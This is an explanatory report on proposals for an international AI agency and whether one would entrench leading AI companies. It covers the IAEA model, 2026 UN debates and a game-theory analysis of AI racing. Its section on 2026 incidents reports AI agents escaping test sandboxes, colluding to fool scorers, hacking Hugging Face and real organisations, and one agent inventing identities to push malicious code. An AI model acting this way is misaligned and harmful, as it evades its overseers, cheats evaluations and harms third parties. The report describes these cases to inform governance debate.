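# An international AI agency and the risk of entrenching large AI companies

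## What an international AI agency would be and who has proposed one

An international AI agency would be a permanent body, created by several states, that sets rules for advanced artificial intelligence, checks compliance with them, or decides who may build the most capable systems. No such agency exists, but since 2023 politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have called for one, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

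Supporters say advanced AI needs an international overseer because a dangerous system built in one country can harm all the others, and because a government that regulates alone fears losing the lead to a rival. Critics say the overseer would protect today's leading companies from competition. Both could be right, in which case the choice is how much of that protection to accept for a given gain in safety.

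The critics' case, which this report calls the entrenchment argument, is roughly that rules cost money to obey and much of the cost is fixed. A safety audit that a company with billions in revenue would barely notice can put a firm of twenty people out of business. If a licence is required, a newcomer must also wait for permission to do what established companies are already doing. Officials who write the rules need technical advice, and many of the people best placed to give it work for the established companies, which tend to offer their own practices as the standard. An international agency would then make the result hard to undo, because a company shut out in one country could not simply move to another, and because amending a treaty usually takes longer than amending a law. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying about the danger, since a chief executive can sincerely fear the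 technology and still prefer the rule that suits his company.

### Frontier models, compute and licences

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. The models that qualify change quickly. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a survey of bodies that might govern AI, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

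A rule needs something steadier to hold on to, and the usual candidate is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer.

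The EU's figure is an example of a threshold, a level above which a rule applies. Lawmakers can also base thresholds on capability (what a model can do in tests) or on a company's revenue. Compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough proxy for danger and becomes a worse one over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. As methods improve, models below the threshold can gain abilities that only models above it had before.

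Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, without prior permission. It is much stronger than a duty to report, which only requires a developer to tell the authorities what it is doing. The threshold above which a model requires a licence matters about as much to the entrenchment argument as the licence itself. If only the richest companies train models above the threshold, only they need a licence, but if it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, newcomers start to need one too.

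### What the IAEA does

States founded the IAEA in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the UN General Assembly. Its mandate is to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to apply safeguards, which are declarations, accounting and inspections meant to show that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Its inspectors can enter a country only under an agreement that the state has signed with the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign one.

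National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement with the agency, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Taken literally, "an IAEA for AI" would therefore inspect by consent and would not license AI training, though people who use the phrase often mean a body with stronger powers.

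In 1946 American officials proposed a stronger body, an Atomic Development Authority that would have owned and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. The weaker arrangement that followed entrenches some states over others, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

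### Kinds of institution

Ho and colleagues start by listing eight jobs that need doing. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building agreement about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing hardware. The paper then sorts the jobs into four institutions.

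A *Commission on Frontier AI* would gather experts to establish what is known about the technology's benefits and dangers. It would most resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but in 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments would also have strong reasons to pressure the experts.

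An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set international standards, help countries implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the checks get more intrusive. They also worry that standards bodies work too slowly to keep up with AI.

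A *Frontier AI Collaborative*, a partnership between governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi does with vaccines. But a general-purpose model worth sharing may also be capable enough to misuse. An *AI Safety Project*, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need for safety work. It would depend on companies granting that access, and it might draw safety researchers away from the labs that build the models.

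Ho and colleagues' table of key challenges for each institution leaves out competition between companies, which is a real omission. Of the paper's eleven authors, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another did contract work for OpenAI. Supporters of the entrenchment argument would point to these affiliations, but they prove little, because the other six authors came from universities and research institutes and the paper doesn't press for any particular agency.

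Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization also combines powers that would affect a company trying to enter the market very differently. Under "monitoring compliance" alone, they include audits, certificates and licences.

| Kind of body | What it does | Nearest existing example | What it could deny a developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | Assesses the evidence and publishes it | IPCC | Nothing |
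| Standards body | Writes common rules and tests for states or companies to adopt | International Civil Aviation Organization | Nothing directly, though states may shut out products that fall short |
| Inspectorate | Checks whether states or developers keep the rules | IAEA | A clean report |
| Licensing authority | Grants or withholds permission to train or release a model | International Seabed Authority, which controls mineral exploration on the international seabed | Permission to operate |
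| Joint laboratory | Does research or builds models for several states together | CERN | Use of its models and, in the most ambitious plans, the right to build a rival |

The entrenchment argument barely applies to a scientific panel and applies most strongly to a licensing authority. For a standards body, its strength depends on who writes the standards and what happens to those who fail to meet them. A joint laboratory could weaken or strengthen the incumbents. It might become a public competitor to them, or one of their largest customers if it contracted with frontier developers for access, as Ho and colleagues suggest.

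### Proposals from 2023 to the summer of 2026

The idea reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 16 May Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Six days later he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that something like the IAEA would probably be needed eventually. Projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be free to work without licences or audits. This exemption is the natural reply to the argument that an agency would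 entrench large companies, but its value depends on how well the threshold is set.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA and that only member states could create it.

The member states chose a milder option. In September 2024, an advisory body convened by Guterres recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and deferred an agency with powers of verification and enforcement until the risks became more serious. Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted that month, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

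The United States has opposed even a UN scientific panel on AI, so a licensing authority looks a long way off. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no, AP (2026) reported. The vote was 117 to 2, according to *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, a report by Egypt's Shorouk News. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to the influence of authoritarian regimes. The panel can't take authority from anyone, because its members, whom the UN picked from more than 2,600 candidates for three-year terms, only study the technology's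 effects and report on them.

About a week after the vote, on 19 February, Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, with the ability to respond quickly as circumstances changed. He was asking for a far more powerful body than the one his own government had just voted against. (OpenAI has since also put forward a plan for a forum under American leadership.)

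The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The panel had published a preliminary report a week earlier. *The fever in Geneva*, by Inegbedion, says the panel's members warned in the report that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. In terms of the table above, the UN now has a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, but no standards body for frontier AI and no inspectorate.

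### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in New York, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement that asks for more. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories say that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. One case behind that sentence, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts, was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The signatories make three requests:

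1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency (in part by sharing reports of serious safety incidents), and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
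3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch. They came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, with Ursula von der Leyen signing for the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Leaders of other countries could still add their names. Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request for an institution. The UN's scientific panel also released a brief that day on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

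The United States and China did not sign, and the published text gives no reason. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also lists Britain and France as non-signatories, and reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds.

The institution in the third request would combine a standards body with part of an inspectorate. The signatories do not mention licences. They propose that states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is much less than OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. The entrenchment argument applies more to the first request, which would make testing mandatory and require evaluators to be "qualified". The Call does not specify the tests or who would qualify as an evaluator, so somebody will have to decide both.

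The larger difficulty is that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are not among the signatories. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an institution made up of the signatories would write standards for companies mostly based outside its members' territory. It would still have some leverage. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries without international certification, just as they keep out flights from places that fail aviation standards. But Ho and colleagues also think that a group that starts without the frontier states may find it harder to enlist them later.

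### At the UN since September 2026

Two days after the Call's launch, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio named catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and the concentration of power as three threats that need international cooperation. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast systems for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities.

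The governments involved were further apart than the experts and executives. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative flatly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly. This reverses the entrenchment argument, because the lack of an international regime is what protects the leader. China has an interest in saying so as the second-placed power, but President Trump gave the claim some support when he told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there.

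On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He did not name an institution to provide this oversight. He also wants countries to use comparable assessments and common terminology, and to share what they learn from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

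Power was as much a theme in Bridgetown as safety. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Guterres said that power was passing from states to a small number of companies and people, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that only governments willing to regulate could restrain this shift. They see regulation as a remedy for the corporate dominance that critics expect it to cause. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, reported by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate statement, the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. His proposal gives critics a strong example, because industry leaders have already signed the statement that would become a condition of entry.

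UN members disagreed that same week about the UN's role. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. (*Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), from the Russian outlet 72news.ru, reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.) Brazil, India and China voted for it. The resolution's sponsors oppose the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and want wider access for developing nations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet and so not a neutral source.

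According to EconoTimes, the opponents gave mostly procedural reasons. Britain said the text lacked consensus, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Norway also voted against it, two months after its prime minister had helped launch the Call for Control. This suggests that a government that wants a UN institution for AI will not necessarily support every UN text on the subject, especially one from Russia. The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December 2026, Guterres's last month in office, so his successor will be responsible for meeting the one-year deadline he set in Bridgetown.

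The next large AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, after earlier ones at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss hosts have set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither mentions a new institution. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, is the Swiss delegate in charge of carrying out the priorities, and that the government has said sponsors who help pay the summit's running costs of about 6 million Swiss francs may not exert undue influence on it.

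## The safety case for an international body

Governments already regulate dangerous technologies at home, so supporters of an international AI agency have to show that governments cannot manage AI separately. They make four claims: harm from advanced AI crosses borders, competition puts the cautious at a disadvantage, developers can move to countries with lax rules, and most states cannot test the models themselves. These claims rest on different assumptions, and they don't all support the same kind of agency.

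### The four premises

The easiest claim to accept is that the harm crosses borders. A model that can break into computers can reach machines all over the internet, wherever its developer is. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body that studied the question, describe the companies, models, data flows and harms as "all transnational". Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) adds that most African countries consume frontier models without producing any, yet may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. But spam also crosses borders without needing an agency like the IAEA, so the case for an agency also depends on the harm being something a country cannot fend off with its own defences.

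The claim about competition holds only if being first is worth a lot and a developer that slows down expects its rivals to carry on. People inside the companies say both are true. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". It also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that even worried developers fear slowing down because others could forge ahead. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but move them as the race intensifies.

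However, competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. OpenAI paused some of its training, though only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run, even though no agreement obliged its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the cost of the delay as significant.

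The relocation claim is the weakest of the four, at least at the frontier. A developer would need a country with both lax rules and enough computing power, and there are very few candidates. Miailhe puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. A government can also apply its rules to anything sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. The claim gets stronger as the compute needed for a given capability falls, and the threat of leaving can deter a government from legislating even if nobody leaves. Mail & Guardian lists the fear of driving research elsewhere among the reasons governments have struggled to agree. But under the entrenchment argument, preventing relocation would also trap small companies that were refused a licence at home.

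Testing a frontier model takes skilled staff, computing power and the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can switch off the developers' filters against misuse because the companies treat it as a trusted partner. Few governments have that kind of access, and Chesterman and Hall expect many to import rules and tools designed elsewhere. Small countries often rely on foreign test results for aircraft, so the premise still needs a reason why a country could not do the same for AI. The obvious reason is mistrust, since Beijing is unlikely to accept Washington's word that an American model is safe, and Washington is unlikely to accept Beijing's word about a Chinese one. Institutes in friendlier countries, from Canada to Kenya, already cooperate through a network run from Britain, according to Miailhe.

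A lack of testing capacity is therefore an argument for a shared testing service, which would not need the power to forbid anything. Chesterman and Hall propose something close to this, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build expertise, but would not license every model. They would let a coalition of willing states begin without the United States and China. That makes sense for a testing service, but an agency meant to address a race to develop AI would need both countries to take part.

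### A two-country game

A toy example with invented numbers shows the conditions a race requires. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A simple promise doesn't solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its word.

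Suppose an agency detects racing with probability p, and a country caught racing faces a penalty F. The expected penalty for racing is then pF.

- If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − pF by racing. Restraint is better when pF > 1.
- If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 − pF by racing. Restraint is again better when pF > 1.

Once pF exceeds 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the other country does. If the agency catches one racer in four (p = 0.25), F must exceed 4, which is everything a lone racer stood to gain. At p = 0.5 a penalty just above 2 is enough, and at p = 0.1 it must exceed 10. Supporters propose inspections and chip tracking to raise p, and trade penalties to raise F.

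The 1 in this condition comes from the payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones. If a lone racer got 10 instead of 4, it would gain 7 by cheating on a restrained rival, and at p = 0.25 the penalty would have to exceed 28. Other countries might have no penalty large enough to deter a government that thought the winner would dominate the world. The model also assumes that someone can impose the penalty. A penalty that depended on the Security Council would not deter the United States or China, because either could veto it.

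Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse a restrained country with probability q, it faces an average penalty of qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.05, F must exceed 5. If q were as high as p, no penalty would satisfy the condition.

The problem may be easier than it looks, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and B can answer A's cheating by racing in every later round. A would then get 4 in the round it cheats and 1 in every round after, instead of 3 in every round. Neither country gains by cheating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Restraint could therefore hold even without a separate penalty for cheating, provided that each country can see what the other did and that a single round isn't enough to win the race for good.

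The table also treats racing alone as the best outcome for a country. Anyone who expects advanced AI to escape its developer's control would dispute that. Suppose the lone racer's payoff is only 2, because its own system may escape its control. Each country then prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so it needs proof that the other is holding back more than it needs a penalty for racing. Governments that took the danger very seriously could therefore manage with a weaker agency than governments that were only half convinced of it.

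Finally, the players in this game are countries, but companies do the racing, and each country has several. Some supporters of licensing expect that having fewer developers would reduce racing. A game with one player per country can't test that, and it doesn't account for the harm of losing the competition that a licence would suppress.

### The incidents of 2026

Supporters can now point to real events, above all the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. It meant the agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to work separately and offline. By 8 July some of them had reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages, and had turned the same server into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and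 collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next two days agents ran their own code on the company's servers and gained administrator-level access to several server clusters. About 700 agents joined in, most often to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, most already had the answers, and the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. The disclosure reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

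Most of this was a failure inside one company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

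An international inspectorate would probably not have prevented the damage. The Call for Control asks for tests before deployment, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of it. Inspectors counting chips would have seen an ordinary data centre. A rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests might have worked, but the US government could impose that rule by itself.

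OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. After a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, the models had internet access although their instructions said they had none. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7, an older model, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

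Moving dangerous tests from companies to a public body, national or international, does not make them safe. The *Incident Report* from AISI, a public tester, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and it concedes that it was too slow to reconsider that choice as models improved.

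An international body might have helped by passing warnings between testers quickly. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, one of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents. Neither organisation's post mentions a warning in between. If developers had to report serious incidents within hours to a body that alerted every tester, AISI might have cut the connection in time. It might also have ignored the alert, because OpenAI's disclosure had been public since 21 July. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which includes an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the monitor relies on news reports, so it can't warn testers before an incident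 becomes public.

An agency could also give investigators better access. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. They could not examine how well OpenAI's protections had worked or how far the intrusion had spread. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An official investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to negotiate the scope of its investigation with the company. Governments could set up national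 investigators, as many have for air crashes. An international one would be most useful when the victim was in one country and the developer was in another whose government did not want to investigate.

### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many proposals borrow from the nuclear regime, so critics attack its record. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, notes that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the original five. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread. Most US allies chose not to build nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and some people in South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering that choice.

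The count is a little unfair to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and Israel probably had a usable weapon before it took effect in 1970. Only North Korea joined, cheated and then announced that it was leaving. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building a bomb. Alliances don't rule out a role for the treaty, since a country that relies on an ally's protection still wants to know that its neighbours aren't building one. But the states most determined to have nuclear weapons never joined or pulled out, and the treaty's inspections could not stop them, which should worry supporters of an AI agency.

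Iran stayed in, and its case shows that detection and enforcement are separate tasks. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) recounts that in the days before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Grossi, the head of the IAEA, repeatedly said he could not be sure the country's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. He also criticised Iran for failing to give credible answers about three undeclared sites that it had run until the early 2000s. The inspectors had raised the alarm, but it was the Israeli and American air forces that imposed the penalty. Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse to attack, and then suspended its cooperation with the agency. In 2026 Grossi could say only that almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still underground at Isfahan. In the terms of the game, an agency can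 provide detection (p), but states have to impose the penalty (F), and a violent penalty can reduce p.

Some supporters prefer other precedents. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, add infectious diseases to the list of global risks that the world has learned to govern. Miailhe points to the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but it didn't limit the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists reported the ozone hole seven weeks later, and within about two years governments had agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. But scientists could measure the hole and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas there is no agreed measure of AI's danger and no harmless replacement for the most capable models. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*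 cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created quickly after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both show that governments can move fast, but both began as groups of broadly friendly countries.

### Other objections

Free Beacon also argues that an agreement would bind only the side that keeps its word. It says Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to attack Taiwanese government websites, and that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under attack. Mail & Guardian reports a similar fear in Washington, that binding constraints would weaken American firms while China advanced, but concludes that mistrust strengthens the case for internationally verified standards. The game partly supports that conclusion, because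 a country that restrains alone gets the worst payoff, 0, and so is right to demand verification before it signs. But it is also right to refuse if verification is poor. No treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an agreement could cover only future models.

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Miailhe offers this as a precedent, but the promise was easy to make because neither government had much to gain by breaking it, whereas limits on training would require both to give up something they want.

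Another objection is that national rules would be enough. By Miailhe's figures, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so two regulators could cover most of the frontier. The summer's incidents fit this view rather well, since they came from two American companies and one British public body, each under a government able to regulate it. Chesterman and Hall reply that national regulation is "necessary but insufficient". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, calls voluntary self-regulation by the companies "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter covered by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). That is an argument against leaving regulation to the companies, but it doesn't show that national law would fail.

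The better reply is that a government with the power to regulate may still hold back because it fears losing the race to a rival. Mail & Guardian notes that a US executive order of June 2026 rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in a policy built around national competitiveness. If that fear is preventing national rules, an agreement with the rival would make them possible. It might require only the two countries and an inspector they both trusted, which is much less than a global agency, but the rest of the world would then live under rules written by the US and China.

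The danger itself is uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 percent within a decade. These are personal judgements rather than measurements. The Mail & Guardian favours a strong UN role but still calls apocalyptic claims "unproven". It also reports that some political and technology leaders suspect the companies of using such warnings to entrench their dominance.

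The incidents don't settle the safety case. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. But the tests ran without many of the protections that surround released models. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing, and Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to operational failures than to model misalignment.

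How much this doubt matters depends on the agency's powers. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd can still want developers to report attacks by their software on third parties, because several have already happened and reporting them costs little. An authority that could forbid a company to train a model would cost far more and do more to reduce competition. The evidence from the summer of 2026 is not enough to justify such an authority without a judgement about what later models will be able to do.

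## Setting common standards and certifying countries

An agency could have real force without ever dealing with a company. Under jurisdictional certification, each government regulates its own developers, the agency checks whether the government does so properly, and countries that pass restrict their AI trade with countries that fail. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) developed this design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and named the agency the International AI Organization. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft. Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, returned to it in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI, but thinks a standards body could be running within months.

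Certification appeals to governments with frontier developers mainly because it protects secrets. International inspectors might take training methods back to their own countries. Under certification they do not need to enter the laboratory, because the agency examines the national regulator, which in turn examines the company. The 2023 report excludes military AI on the grounds that agreement there will take longer.

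### From declaration to trade ban

The founders can create the body without a treaty by announcing it in a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Its members then agree on standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players would be enough to begin with.

The 2023 report outlines one possible set of standards. Each country would license models trained with more than a set amount of compute (for example, 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies and projects. An international agency that issues no licences itself could therefore still spread licensing to every member country, and the entrenchment argument would apply to the national regulators.

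Under Trager's 2026 list of possible standards, which does not mention licences, governments would ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also make companies accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations, and let AI build its own successors only under strict supervision and with people able to stop the process.

Each member then writes the standards into its own law, in whatever form suits its legal system. The United States has not done this, although some US developers now say they want it to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published five principles for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, and a regulator that can ban the release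 of models that prove too dangerous. A country with such a law would probably meet most of Trager's standards.

Next, the agency reviews the law and assesses whether the regulator can enforce it. Checking the law is easy because laws are public. Trager points out that the agency doesn't need to visit California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. He suggests checking what happens in practice by collecting data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and by making agreements under which the developers share information directly.

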